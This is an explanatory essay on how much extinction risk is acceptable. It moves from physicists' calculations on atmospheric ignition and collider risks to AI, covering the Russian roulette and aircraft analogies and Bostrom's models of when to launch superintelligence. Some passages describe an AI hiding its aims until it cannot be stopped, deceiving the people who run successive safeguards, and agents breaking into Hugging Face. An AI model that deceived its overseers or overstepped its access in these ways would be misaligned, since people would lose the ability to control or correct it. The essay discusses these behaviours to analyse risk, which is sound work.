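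Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were right about nitrogen, but bomb designers were wrong about lithium a few years later. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, describes the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which a bomb designed to yield 6 megatons yielded 15 because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium would stay inert. An error that large, a factor of 2.5, in the reaction rate of nitrogen would have exceeded the safety factor of 1.6. The three had guarded against such errors by assuming the worst about each reaction they considered, but this could not protect them from a reaction they had not thought of.

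### The limit attributed to Arthur Compton

Compton is the only member of the bomb project known to have named an acceptable risk, which he did in a 1959 interview with the novelist Pearl Buck. According to Buck's text, quoted in AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, he would have stopped if the chances that the explosion would vaporise the Earth were "more than approximately three in one million". Calculation then "proved the figures slightly less", and the project went on.

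Press accounts often misstate Compton's limit of three in a million as one in three million. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) says Compton approved the test after finding odds "slightly less" than one in three million. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, which draws on the Guardian, gives the same figure, as does the science journalist John Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. The error makes Compton look more cautious than he was, because his actual limit was nine times as large. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that limit would have allowed roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

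Bethe denied that there was any such probability. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote in 1976, and he said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. He had sounded less certain just after the war. *Time* reported that he told a Senate committee ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", and in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bethe (1946) called public concern about it "very well taken".

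The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found nothing in the 1946 report that could yield a probability. When he asked Bethe about the figure through a colleague in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and called it "far, far too large". Kent still thinks Compton probably said it, because Compton lived for three years after the interview appeared and never corrected it, although it portrayed him as gambling with humanity's future.

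Compton and Bethe may have meant different things by probability. Bethe was describing nature, and nitrogen either can sustain the reaction or cannot. Compton could only have been describing how sure the physicists were, and in 1945 they were not completely sure. His number is worthless as a calculation, but it may show how much risk he was willing to accept. This was during the war, when he and Oppenheimer feared that Germany would build the bomb first, according to Nautilus. Even then he thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

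### Tegmark's "Compton constant"

Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants AI companies to do a similar calculation before they release a superintelligence. In May 2025 he told the Guardian that each company should work out a "Compton constant", the probability that such a system escapes human control. His own calculation put it at 90%. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said. He believed that if several companies arrived at a shared figure, it would create the political will for global safety rules. He and three of his students also recommend the calculation in a paper.

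The name is a little misleading, because people remember Compton for a limit and Tegmark is asking for an estimate. In the interview he did not say how high the constant would have to be for a company to stop. His estimate of 90% is 300,000 times the risk that Compton would reportedly have accepted, but the two figures are for different events, since people could lose control of an AI system and survive. Tegmark's figure is therefore compatible with much lower estimates of the risk of extinction. Someone who accepted it, and thought that losing control had a one-in-nine chance of causing extinction, would put the risk of extinction from building a superintelligence at 10%.

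### The survival of the Moon and stars

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, smashes gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. In 1999, the year before it started, press reports suggested that it might destroy the Earth. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts how the physicist Frank Wilczek called one such disaster "not plausible" and set off a surge of media inquiries. Brookhaven's director asked Wilczek and three other physicists to assess the danger. A group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, made its own assessment. CERN had a stake in the matter, since a delay at Brookhaven could have affected its own plans for a collider.

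Both groups focused on strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing a type of quark that ordinary atoms lack. A positively charged strangelet would repel atomic nuclei and do no harm, but a negatively charged one would attract them and, if it lasted long enough, might keep absorbing them until it had consumed the planet. Theory gave strong reasons to think no such strangelet exists, and the Brookhaven panel considered the disaster "firmly excluded" on that basis alone.

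The physicists also wanted evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays, which are fast nuclei from space, have been hitting the Moon for 4.5 billion years, and some of the collisions resemble those in RHIC. Suppose that each has the same small chance *q* of producing a killer strangelet. If there have been *M* collisions on the Moon and there will be *R* at RHIC, the expected number of killer strangelets is *qM* on the Moon and *qR* at RHIC. The Moon still exists, so *qM* is probably not much more than 1, and the risk at RHIC is then at most about

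*R*/*M*

The two kinds of collision don't match exactly. A cosmic ray that hits the Moon throws debris forward at high speed, and a strangelet in that debris might break up as it slowed down. RHIC's beams meet head-on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest. The Brookhaven panel therefore calculated several upper bounds on the risk over RHIC's planned ten years, from 2 × 10^-11 on its most favourable assumptions to 10^-5 on its most cautious. The CERN group looked at stars. If collisions in space made dangerous strangelets, some would end up in stars and destroy them, and astronomers would see more supernovae than they do. This gave a bound of 2 × 10^-8, or 2 × 10^-6 for a strangelet that took up to a billion years to destroy the Earth.

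CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which started in 2008, raised the same worries at higher energies. Kent reports that the CERN group had already looked at the heavy-ion experiment planned for the LHC, but considered its own bounds inadequate and suggested further study. CERN's 2008 safety review again relied on cosmic rays, and calculated that their collisions with the Earth had already been equivalent to about 100,000 LHC programmes. The Earth's survival was weaker evidence about microscopic black holes, because one made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the Earth, while one made in a collider could be slow enough to stay. Physicists therefore also looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which have survived even though they are dense enough to stop a fast black hole.

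In a note added in 2015, Kent points out that the Brookhaven bounds assume an expected number of one killer strangelet over the Moon's lifetime. The chance of none would then be e^-1, or about 37%, so the Moon's survival would not be very surprising. To rule out a value of *q* with 95% confidence, the expected number must be three, because e^-3 is about 5%. This makes each bound three times weaker.

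The Brookhaven panel's first draft gave a weakest bound of one in 10,000 and described it as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent guesses that the panel confused ruling out an almost certain disaster with ruling out a one in 10,000 chance of one. If disaster at RHIC were almost certain, the Moon would have met some 10,000 killer strangelets, and its chance of surviving would have been e^-10,000, effectively zero. But if the chance of disaster were one in 10,000, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival does not rule out a risk of that size.

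The CERN group made a similar mistake when it wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs, so if the risk of destroying the Earth is bounded at 2 × 10^-8 per run, the expected number of such disasters could be as high as one.

### Expected deaths and Kent's limit

Kent mainly criticized both groups for not considering how many people would die. He multiplied their bounds by the world population at the time, about six billion. The CERN group's main bound of 2 × 10^-8, which it had called "safe and stringent", allowed 120 expected deaths. Brookhaven's weakest bound, which the panel had tightened to 10^-5, allowed 60,000 expected deaths.

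These are upper bounds, and Kent accepted that the true risk might well be zero. But he argued that anyone who relies on a bound alone should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were as high as the bound allows. He also made two common assumptions of risk analysis, that people dislike gambles and that many deaths together are at least as bad as the same number separately. Under these assumptions, a 2 × 10^-8 chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad as certainly killing 120. Kent wrote that no government would have authorised RHIC if a radiation leak were certain to kill 120 members of the public. Alvaro de Rujula, who led the CERN group, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

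To find out what limit would be acceptable, Kent started from British policy on nuclear waste:

1. The National Radiological Protection Board limited the risk of certain rare accidents at disposal sites to one in a million a year. Such an accident would typically kill fewer than ten people, and Kent took five as representative.
2. Killing six billion people is about a billion times worse than killing five, so the limit must be a billion times lower, at 10^-15 a year.
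3. Extinction would also prevent future lives. Ten billion people, living 100 years each, for the billion years that the Earth may remain habitable, make 10^17 lives. That is ten million times today's population, in round figures, and the limit falls to 10^-22 a year.

Kent considered the third step controversial and left readers free to reject it. The second step scales the limit in inverse proportion to the number of deaths. Applying the same scaling to the British criterion for industrial accidents gives a limit of about 10^-12. Kent's result is lower because it starts from the waste rules, which are stricter.

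| Figure | What it is | Probability | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven panel, weakest bound | Most the risk could be, over ten years | 10^-5 | 80,000 |
| Compton, according to Buck | Limit for one test | 3 × 10^-6 | 24,000 |
| CERN group, main bound | Most the risk could be, over ten years | 2 × 10^-8 | 160 |
| Russell | Limit per year | 10^-8 to 10^-9 | 8 to 80 |
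| Brookhaven panel, strongest bound | Most the risk could be, over ten years | 2 × 10^-11 | 0.16 |
| Kent, living people only | Limit per year | 10^-15 | 0.000008 |

The CERN bound is 2 × 10^-9 a year, which is within Russell's range. Brookhaven's weakest bound is one in a million a year, 100 times the looser end of that range. Russell's limit would itself fail Kent's test, since it allows up to 80 expected deaths a year. But many useful industries kill more people than that, so failing the test rules out only an activity whose benefits are as modest as RHIC's.

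Kent conceded that a discovery at RHIC might one day save many lives, and that counting such benefits could justify a looser limit than 10^-15. But supporters would then have to argue that the risk was worth taking, when they had told the public that it was negligible. He was less persuaded by the complaint that his limits would stop all progress, because further theoretical work, perhaps with some cautious preliminary experiments, could almost certainly have tightened the bounds on the risk from RHIC.

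Kent also rejected what people at CERN and Brookhaven called the asteroid test, which, like Russell's second benchmark, compares an artificial risk of extinction with the natural risk from asteroids. He put that natural risk at 10^-8 to 10^-9 a year, the same range Russell proposes for AI. He objected that an unavoidable danger does not entitle anybody to impose an avoidable one. If an industry killed 10,000 unwilling people a year, few would accept the excuse that far more people die of natural causes.

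### How far AI developers could follow these examples

Teller raised his worry three years before the Trinity test, when the answer could still affect the project. Brookhaven commissioned its assessment only after the press took an interest, when the collider was almost ready. Kent wanted people to agree on an acceptable risk well before any such experiment, in debates that included experts with no stake in it. In a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he favoured having someone play devil's advocate, because even a one-in-a-million chance of error in a safety argument is "alarmingly high" when the whole world is at risk.

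The colliders also provide better evidence than Trinity for publishing such calculations. The public knew nothing about the risk of ignition when the bomb went off. The Brookhaven panel released its draft, and after Kent criticised it, the panel withdrew its reassuring descriptions of the bounds and said that it did not attempt to decide what risk was acceptable. The correction had less effect on the decision to authorise RHIC. By Kent's account, the US government had based that decision partly on the original draft, and Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that draft in April 2003.

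AI developers would find it much harder to copy the calculations themselves. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller knew which quantities decided the outcome and could compute each one from established physics. AI researchers have no comparable theory of intelligence, as AI Impacts notes, and nobody has ever dealt with an intelligence more capable than all humans. There is also no equivalent of the Moon, since nobody knows of a superintelligence that arose naturally and did no harm.

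Without such a theory, assuming the worst is also less informative. Nitrogen nuclei cannot fuse more often than they collide, so the physicists could assume the worst and still get a finite reaction rate, which turned out to be too low to ignite the atmosphere. Nothing similar limits how badly a superintelligence might behave. A developer who assumed the worst at every uncertain step would conclude that disaster was certain, without learning anything about the system. Physicists could dismiss the warning about nitrogen only because they could do the calculation, though sceptics take Trinity as a reason to demand more evidence from people who warn of disaster.

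Biologists in the 1970s were in a position more like that of AI developers. They had learned to combine DNA from different organisms and feared they might create a deadly pathogen, but they had no theory for calculating the chance. In 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers to halt some of the experiments, and they complied even though many disagreed. The next year, a conference at Asilomar in California let most of the work resume under strict rules and ruled out the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health made the rules a condition of funding, then gradually relaxed them as the experiments proved mostly safe. Berg said in 2007 that the biologists had overestimated the risks, but that caution had been sensible because they had no data.

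## The Russian roulette comparison and what it assumes

A player of Russian roulette loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, holds the gun to their head and pulls the trigger. The chance of death is one in six, or about 16.7%. Critics of AI companies use the game to make an abstract percentage easier to judge, because hardly anyone would play it.

In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (Nautilus, 2023), Tam Hunt, a public policy lawyer and philosopher, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argue that even if developers gave some AI systems benevolent goals, the developers would still be playing Russian roulette with humanity "with a live round in almost every chamber". If five of the six chambers were loaded, the chance of death would be 83%. Hunt and Yampolskiy see no hurry to build superintelligence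 and call for a pause.

Russell directs the comparison at AI companies. In *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), an interview on the podcast The Diary Of A CEO, he said they were coming into people's houses without permission, "putting a gun to the head of our children" and pulling the trigger. He said everyone might die, or the companies might get "incredibly rich". In New Delhi in February 2026 he also blamed governments, telling AFP that letting private companies play Russian roulette with every human being was "a total dereliction of duty" (Courthouse News, *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*).

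### What each author needs the comparison to show

Russell said on the podcast that even by the developers' own estimates, extinction was more likely than death in Russian roulette, citing 25% from Amodei and 30% from Musk. Both figures are above one in six, but other sources give a lower one for Musk, and Amodei's covers more than extinction. The campaign group PauseAI ranks one pull of the trigger among published estimates, below Amodei's and above Musk's. Hubinger's estimate of over 10% in a decade could be above or below one in six. A risk of exactly 10%, spread evenly over the decade, would be like pulling the trigger once a year on a revolver with 95 chambers and one bullet.

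Russell's argument doesn't depend on whether AI is slightly more or less dangerous than Russian roulette, since even a 1% risk would be far above his limit. Hunt and Yampolskiy's argument does depend on a very high probability, which they support by arguing that nobody can solve the problem of controlling a superintelligence. In the Nautilus essay, they say that control would require people to explain the system's decisions, predict them, and verify both. Developers cannot fully explain today's models, and predicting a superintelligence's decisions exactly would require an equal intelligence.

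These premises don't establish that control is impossible. A chess player who cannot predict a strong program's next move can still predict that it will win. Similarly, people might be unable to foresee what an AI system will do and still have good reason to expect it to serve their interests. Russell has worked on this possibility for years and thinks there is a decent chance of guaranteeing safety. He answered "Not yet" when the host of The Diary Of A CEO asked whether he would press a button that stopped all progress in AI.

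All three depend on the loss being irreversible. The comparison to Russian roulette understates this part of their case, because when a player dies, other people survive and can learn from the death.

Russell's comparison also assumes that the gun is pointed at other people. Playing alone is reckless, but aiming the revolver at a stranger is a crime, and adding empty chambers would not make it acceptable. His complaint that nobody asked the public therefore doesn't depend on the odds being as bad as one in six. Hunt and Yampolskiy could make their argument even if everyone on Earth had agreed to take the risk.

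Russell acknowledges that the companies' leaders are in danger too. He believes that each would like to stop, but that investors would replace any leader who stopped alone. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, compares their position to the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. This pressure makes them less like willing gamblers, but it doesn't mean that anyone else has agreed to the risk.

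### The aircraft whose engineers expect a crash

Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) make a related comparison in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, using a passenger plane instead of a revolver. They ask readers to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it say there is a 10% chance that it will crash and kill everyone. They write that technology companies are racing to put all of humanity on that plane.

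The figures came from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts of more than 700 machine-learning researchers who had published at two leading conferences. Many of them had no part in building the systems that companies sell. The 10% came from a question that only 162 of them answered, about the chance that human inability to control AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Other respondents were asked about the same outcome from AI advances of any kind, and their median answer was 5%. That answer should have been at least as high, since the broader question includes loss of control. The answers therefore depended heavily on the wording or on who happened to get which question.

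A 2026 version in Axios is closer to what Hubinger said. It asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing doesn't know how to make it safe. The warning is about a plane the company is still designing, and the present one may be fine. Russell's own version, reported by Fortune (2023), gave no percentage and asked an audience whether they would get on a plane that nobody had ever tested.

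The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa objects that airlines gain nothing by telling customers that flying is risky, whereas AI companies profit from an "aura of omnipotence". If that is true, a warning from an AI company is weaker evidence than the same warning from Boeing. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that many of the experts who signed the 2023 statement warning of extinction were independent of the industry.

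The aircraft is in some ways a fairer comparison than Russian roulette. People board planes because they want to get somewhere, and engineers can repair a plane before it leaves. But passengers can choose not to take the risk, which people cannot do if someone else builds a superintelligence.

### Surviving repeated pulls

A player who survives one round may play another. If one pull has no effect on the next, the chance of surviving *n* of them works like the chance of getting through *n* years at a constant risk *p*:

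(1 − *p*)^*n*

| Risk per pull | Chance of surviving 10 pulls | Chance of surviving 100 pulls |
|---|---|---|
| One in six | 16% | 1 in 83 million |
| 10% | 35% | 1 in 38,000 |
| 1% | 90% | 37% |
| One in 100 million | 99.99999% | 99.9999% |

*How reasonable is taking extinction risk* describes a player who must survive a hundred rounds of Russian roulette and wins a million dollars after each. The player would almost certainly die, and raising the prize to a billion would not change that. The essay applies the same reasoning to humanity. If people keep accepting one more risk of extinction and putting off refusing, extinction is practically guaranteed, so they must refuse now.

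That conclusion fails if the risks shrink quickly enough. Suppose the first pull has a 10% risk and each later pull has half the risk of the one before. Even if the pulls never end, the chance of surviving them all is about 81%. A society could also decide in advance how much total risk it would accept, and stop once it reached that limit.

Hunt and Yampolskiy use repetition differently, treating even one superintelligence as a repeated risk to people for as long as it exists. They cite Ord's argument that humanity's future could last billions of years, and conclude that AI has to stay safe in every decade of it. Controls with a 99% chance of working through any given decade would have only a 37% chance of working for a thousand years.

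### Why successive AI models are not independent pulls

The formula assumes that players spin the cylinder before every pull. If they don't, the risk rises with each empty chamber, from one in six to one in five, then one in four, until the sixth pull is certain to kill. Successive AI models could also become more dangerous, because they become more capable. Russell describes how a system that can do AI research might design a better successor, which would design a still better one.

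Models can also share causes of success or failure, because companies build them with similar methods. Suppose there is an 80% chance that these methods are fairly sound and each new model has a 1% risk of causing extinction. There is a 20% chance that they have a serious flaw, which raises the risk from each model to 46%. The risk from the first model is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 46% = 10%

and the chance of surviving ten models is

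0.8 × 0.99^10 + 0.2 × 0.54^10 ≈ 72%

This is about twice the 35% that the simple formula gives for the same initial risk. Surviving the first model is evidence that the methods are sound, so the risk from the second falls to 6.4%. But the first model is as dangerous as before, and the lower risk afterwards helps only if we survive it.

Bates emphasises this spread between safe and dangerous possibilities in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. A summary on the essay's discussion page, *Dissolving AI Risk*, gives a 33.2% chance that the risk of catastrophically losing control is below 1%, and a 7.6% chance that it is above 35%. Bates' best estimate is 1.6%, but this is a geometric mean, which very low values pull down sharply. In the example above, the geometric mean of 1% and 46%, weighted by their probabilities, is about 2%, yet the first model would still kill everyone in 10% of cases. The ordinary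 average is the right one to use when deciding whether to take a single irreversible risk.

The many models companies have already released are little evidence that superintelligence would be safe, because Russell's fear of extinction doesn't concern current systems, as Prothom Alo reports. In the roulette comparison, releasing these models is like pulling the trigger of an unloaded revolver, which doesn't show what will happen once it is loaded.

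Developers can still learn things from current models that make later ones safer, whereas a Russian roulette player gets no partial warning before the gun fires. OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August 2026, the month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and resumed under tighter controls. But a capable system could hide its aims until people can no longer stop it, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn". In that case, a run of well-behaved models would make developers more confident while the danger grew.

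### Unknown odds, removable bullets and a prize

Nobody can work out the odds for AI by counting bullets and chambers, as a player can in Russian roulette. *The unknowable catastrophe* argues that this is a reason not to play at all, because people who know neither the number of chambers nor the type of bullet have no rational way to weigh the risk against the benefits.

Not knowing the odds doesn't necessarily make the first pull more dangerous. If a revolver is equally likely to hold zero, one or two bullets, the chance of death is one in six, the same as with exactly one bullet. But a sensible player would check the cylinder before pulling the trigger. Unknown odds therefore strengthen the argument for delay and research, if research can reveal something about them. They also make it harder to claim that AI is worse than Russian roulette, because the comparison requires an estimate of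 AI's risk.

Unknown odds are also not necessarily low. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger. It quotes Russell comparing people who dismiss the risk to drivers heading for a cliff who assume they will run out of petrol first.

Developers may be able to reduce the risk before they build superintelligence, like taking bullets out of the gun before pulling the trigger. One in six is therefore a poor forecast, because the odds depend on what developers do first. The chance to reduce the risk also makes building it now harder to defend, unless waiting has serious downsides too. Hunt and Yampolskiy can't easily use this argument for waiting. If control is impossible, a pause cannot make superintelligence controllable, so their reasoning supports never building it.

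The comparison is weakest on benefits. A player of Russian roulette gains little or nothing, whereas Harari and his co-authors accept that AI could help defeat cancer and find new drugs. They answer that the height of a skyscraper of benefits doesn't matter if its foundation collapses. That is true if collapse is certain, but a 10% chance of collapse has to be weighed against a 90% chance of keeping the benefits. For this reason, Bostrom (2026) rejects the roulette comparison in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and likens superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

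Russell estimates the prize, the economic value of AI with general human abilities, at $15 quadrillion, or about $1.9 million per person if shared equally among eight billion people. Few people would play one round of Russian roulette for that sum, though someone who was dying might play for a cure. Russell objects that the companies would collect much of the money while everyone bore the risk, and a larger prize would not resolve that objection.

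A revolver also has one trigger, and the bullet kills at once. AI could cause extinction only through a longer chain of events. Scientific American describes a scenario in which AI arranges the production of a few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases and international monitors fail to stop it. The article says that none of its extinction scenarios could happen by accident, and that each would be immensely hard to carry out.

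The lack of a single trigger weakens the comparison, because people would have chances to intervene. If an AI system had to get past five safeguards, and each had an even chance of stopping it, it would succeed about 3% of the time. But a system that could deceive the people running one safeguard might deceive the others too, in which case multiplying the chances would understate the risk. Without a single trigger, developers would also find it harder to know when to stop, since they might not recognise the decisive release until after they had made it.

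### How many chambers would be enough

Many analogies try to show what AI is like. *Against most AI risk analogies* collects comparisons with engineered viruses, corporations and summoned creatures. The revolver and plane analogies are narrower, and work well for comparing the size of a risk and the way some people impose it on others. Someone who would refuse a one-in-ten chance of death on a plane needs a reason to accept the same chance from AI, and AI companies need a reason to take that chance with other people's lives.

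We can't work out where the limit should be from either comparison. Russell's looser limit is like playing Russian roulette once a year with one bullet in 100 million chambers. Nearly everyone refuses to play with six chambers, but we can't tell from that whether they would want a thousand, a million or 100 million. People regularly accept about a one-in-a-million chance of death to drive a few hundred miles. Airline passengers accept roughly one in ten million on each flight, a million times safer than the plane in the comparison. We can't infer from their choices how much more danger they would tolerate.

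Hunt and Yampolskiy write that with stakes this high "it is not acceptable to have only probabilistic confidence" in control. Taken literally, this would rule out any number of chambers, and so even Russell's one in 100 million. Yet they concede that people have only probabilistic confidence in mathematical proofs.

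## The case for accepting a substantial risk: superintelligence as risky surgery

In his working paper on the timing of superintelligence, public by February 2026, Bostrom objects to comparing its development to Russian roulette. A person who refuses to play Russian roulette can go home unharmed, but humanity has no such option, because everyone now alive will eventually die.

The patient in his surgery comparison has severe heart disease and, without a bypass operation, can expect to live a few more months, with a slowly rising risk of death each day. The operation might kill the patient at once, but if it works, it brings many years of better health. A sensible patient would ask how dangerous the operation is, how fast the disease is progressing and whether a more skilful surgeon will be available soon.

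The disease in this comparison is ordinary mortality, which Bostrom puts at 170,000 deaths a day from illness, ageing and other causes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their book against building superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases, restore old people to youthful health, and help to prevent wars and counter new bioweapons.

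A 10% risk of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths, about as many people as die of ordinary causes in 13 years, at 170,000 a day. If a successful launch ended deaths from these causes, launching today at a 10% risk would therefore lead to about as many expected deaths as waiting 13 years for a system with no risk.

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view in the paper, counting only what happens to people who already exist, so his results concern what would be best for them. He leaves the impersonal view, which also counts people who may exist later, for future work. In the version he posted on an online forum, he adds that this work "might never get done".

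### Launch now or never

In the simplest model, we either launch superintelligence immediately or never launch it. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would lower everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that constant risk, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

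Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − *x* > 0.029, so *x* must be below about 97%.

The general version allows for changes in the quality of life as well as its length:

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence and *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch. The weights *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after the launch. If the death rate stays constant at *m*, the average remaining life is 1/*m* years, so never launching is worth *q*₀/*m*₀ and a successful launch is worth *q*₁/*m*₁. The formula gives the value of *x* at which (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁ equals *q*₀/*m*₀.

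Bostrom also considers a much smaller benefit, a rise in life expectancy from 40 years to 60, perhaps because ageing proves hard to treat. In that case, the highest risk worth taking is about 33%.

| Life expectancy after success | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

By the same formula, if superintelligence added only one year to the 40, a risk of up to 2.4% would be worth taking. The limit would fall to Stuart Russell's one in 100 million only if the gain were about 13 seconds of extra life. Doubts about the benefits can lower Bostrom's limit a great deal, but on a simple count of expected years they cannot plausibly bring it down to Russell's.

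### How long to wait

Few people would choose between launching today and never launching if they could wait for a safer system. Bostrom therefore lets the risk fall by a fixed percentage each year as safety research advances, while people go on dying at the old rate. If the launch takes place after *t* years, the average number of years a person can expect is

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

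The first term is the time a person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive at the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow. The starting risk is *p*₀, and *r* is the rate at which it falls. If the risk falls by a fraction *g* each year, *r* is −ln(1 − *g*), so a fall of 10% a year makes *r* about 0.105.

Finding the *t* that makes *E*(*t*) largest leads to a simple rule. People should launch as soon as the risk has fallen to

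(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

The starting risk affects how long it takes to reach this level but not the level itself. If safety research achieves nothing, *r* is zero and the rule gives the same 97% as before. The delays in the table come from Bostrom, and the last column applies the rule.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% | Launch once risk is down to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
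| None | At once | At once | At once | At once | Never | 97% |
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14.3 years | 35.5 years | 69% |
| 10% | At once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years | 19% |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 1.0% |

Long delays are best only when the starting risk is high and safety research is slow but still useful. Very fast research soon makes the risk small, so there is no reason to wait longer. When research is very slow, many people die during the wait and the launch is hardly any safer. Bostrom's full table appears to contain one error. It lists a wait of 14.3 years for a 95% starting risk that falls by 1% a year, the same wait as for an 80% starting risk, but his formula gives about 31 years.

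Waiting until the risk fell to one in 100 million would take far longer. From a starting risk of 20%, it would take about 160 years if the risk fell by 10% a year, and nearly everyone now alive would be dead by then. If the risk halved every year, it would take 24 years, and about 45% of today's population would die in that time at the model's death rate. Anyone who counts only existing people has to weigh those deaths against the small risk that the last years of waiting would remove.

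### Discounting, quality of life and diminishing returns

Many people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. Bostrom represents this with a discount rate, and his middle value is 3% a year. At that rate, a year of life a century from now counts about a twentieth as much as a year today. The 1,400 years of life after a successful launch are then equivalent to 33 years, and the 40 years without a launch are equivalent to 18. This makes success worth less than twice as much as never launching, instead of 35 times as much.

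Next he supposes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now. This favours launching earlier, but only up to a point. With 3% discounting and a risk that falls by 10% a year, waiting is better whenever the risk is above about 34%, however good life after launch would be. A better future also makes a successful launch more valuable, so people still have a reason to improve their chances of achieving one.

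A further adjustment allows for diminishing returns to extra years of life. Few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying on the spot, although the expected number of years is the same as if they refused. Health economists have found that the value people put on *x* years of life is roughly proportional to *x* raised to a power between 0.65 and 0.85. At Bostrom's middle value of 0.74, doubling one's remaining years makes them only 1.67 times as valuable, so a person would want about a 60% chance of winning before accepting the bet.

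The next table adds these assumptions one at a time. The delays come from Bostrom's tables, and the limits in the second column follow from his formulas.

| Assumptions | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Best delay if risk starts at 20% and falls 10% a year | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years instead of 40 | 97% | 8.1 months | 19% |
| With 3% discounting | 44% | 2.6 years | 15% |
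| And life twice as good | 72% | None | 20% |
| And diminishing returns | 61% | 1.1 years | 18% |

Of the three adjustments, discounting changes the highest acceptable risk the most, while the improvement in quality of life has the largest effect on the best delay. Discounting also makes the highest acceptable risk much more sensitive to doubts about the benefits. The models leave out these doubts by assuming that everyone who survives the launch gets the long life. If survivors instead had only a 1% chance of living 1,400 years and otherwise lived the usual 40, a risk of up to 25% would still be worth taking without discounting. With 3% discounting and no improvement in quality of life, the limit drops to about 0.8%. A person who doubts that superintelligence would defeat ageing, and who is also fairly impatient, could therefore accept the method and still refuse a 10% risk.

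### Fast to capability, then a pause

In the models so far, safety research makes steady progress and a launch is possible at any time. Bostrom then divides the wait into two phases. In the first, nobody can yet build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human abilities in every area, and researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. In the second, developers have the system and are deciding when to deploy it widely. He expects safety research to speed up sharply at the start of the second phase, because researchers can examine the real system and use it in their work. He then expects progress to slow once they have dealt with the easier problems.

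In a typical scenario, the risk falls by 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the next five years and 2% a year after that. A risk of 20% would fall to about 14% after 3.6 months and 10% after 1.3 years. Another five years would only bring it down to 8%, so the best pause ends after 1.3 years. Most of the best pauses Bostrom calculates end at one of the points where progress slows. If AGI were available today, the best pause would be 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80% or more.

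Bostrom also finds that if people could shorten the first phase, it would be best in most of his scenarios to reach AGI as early as possible and then pause, unless the starting risk is very high. Suppose AGI is five years away, and research in the meantime would cut a 20% risk by 5% a year. Those five years would raise the chance of success, after a pause of 1.3 years, from about 90% to 92%, but almost 12% of people would die in that time at the model's death rate. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should move quickly towards AGI and then be ready to slow down before deploying it.

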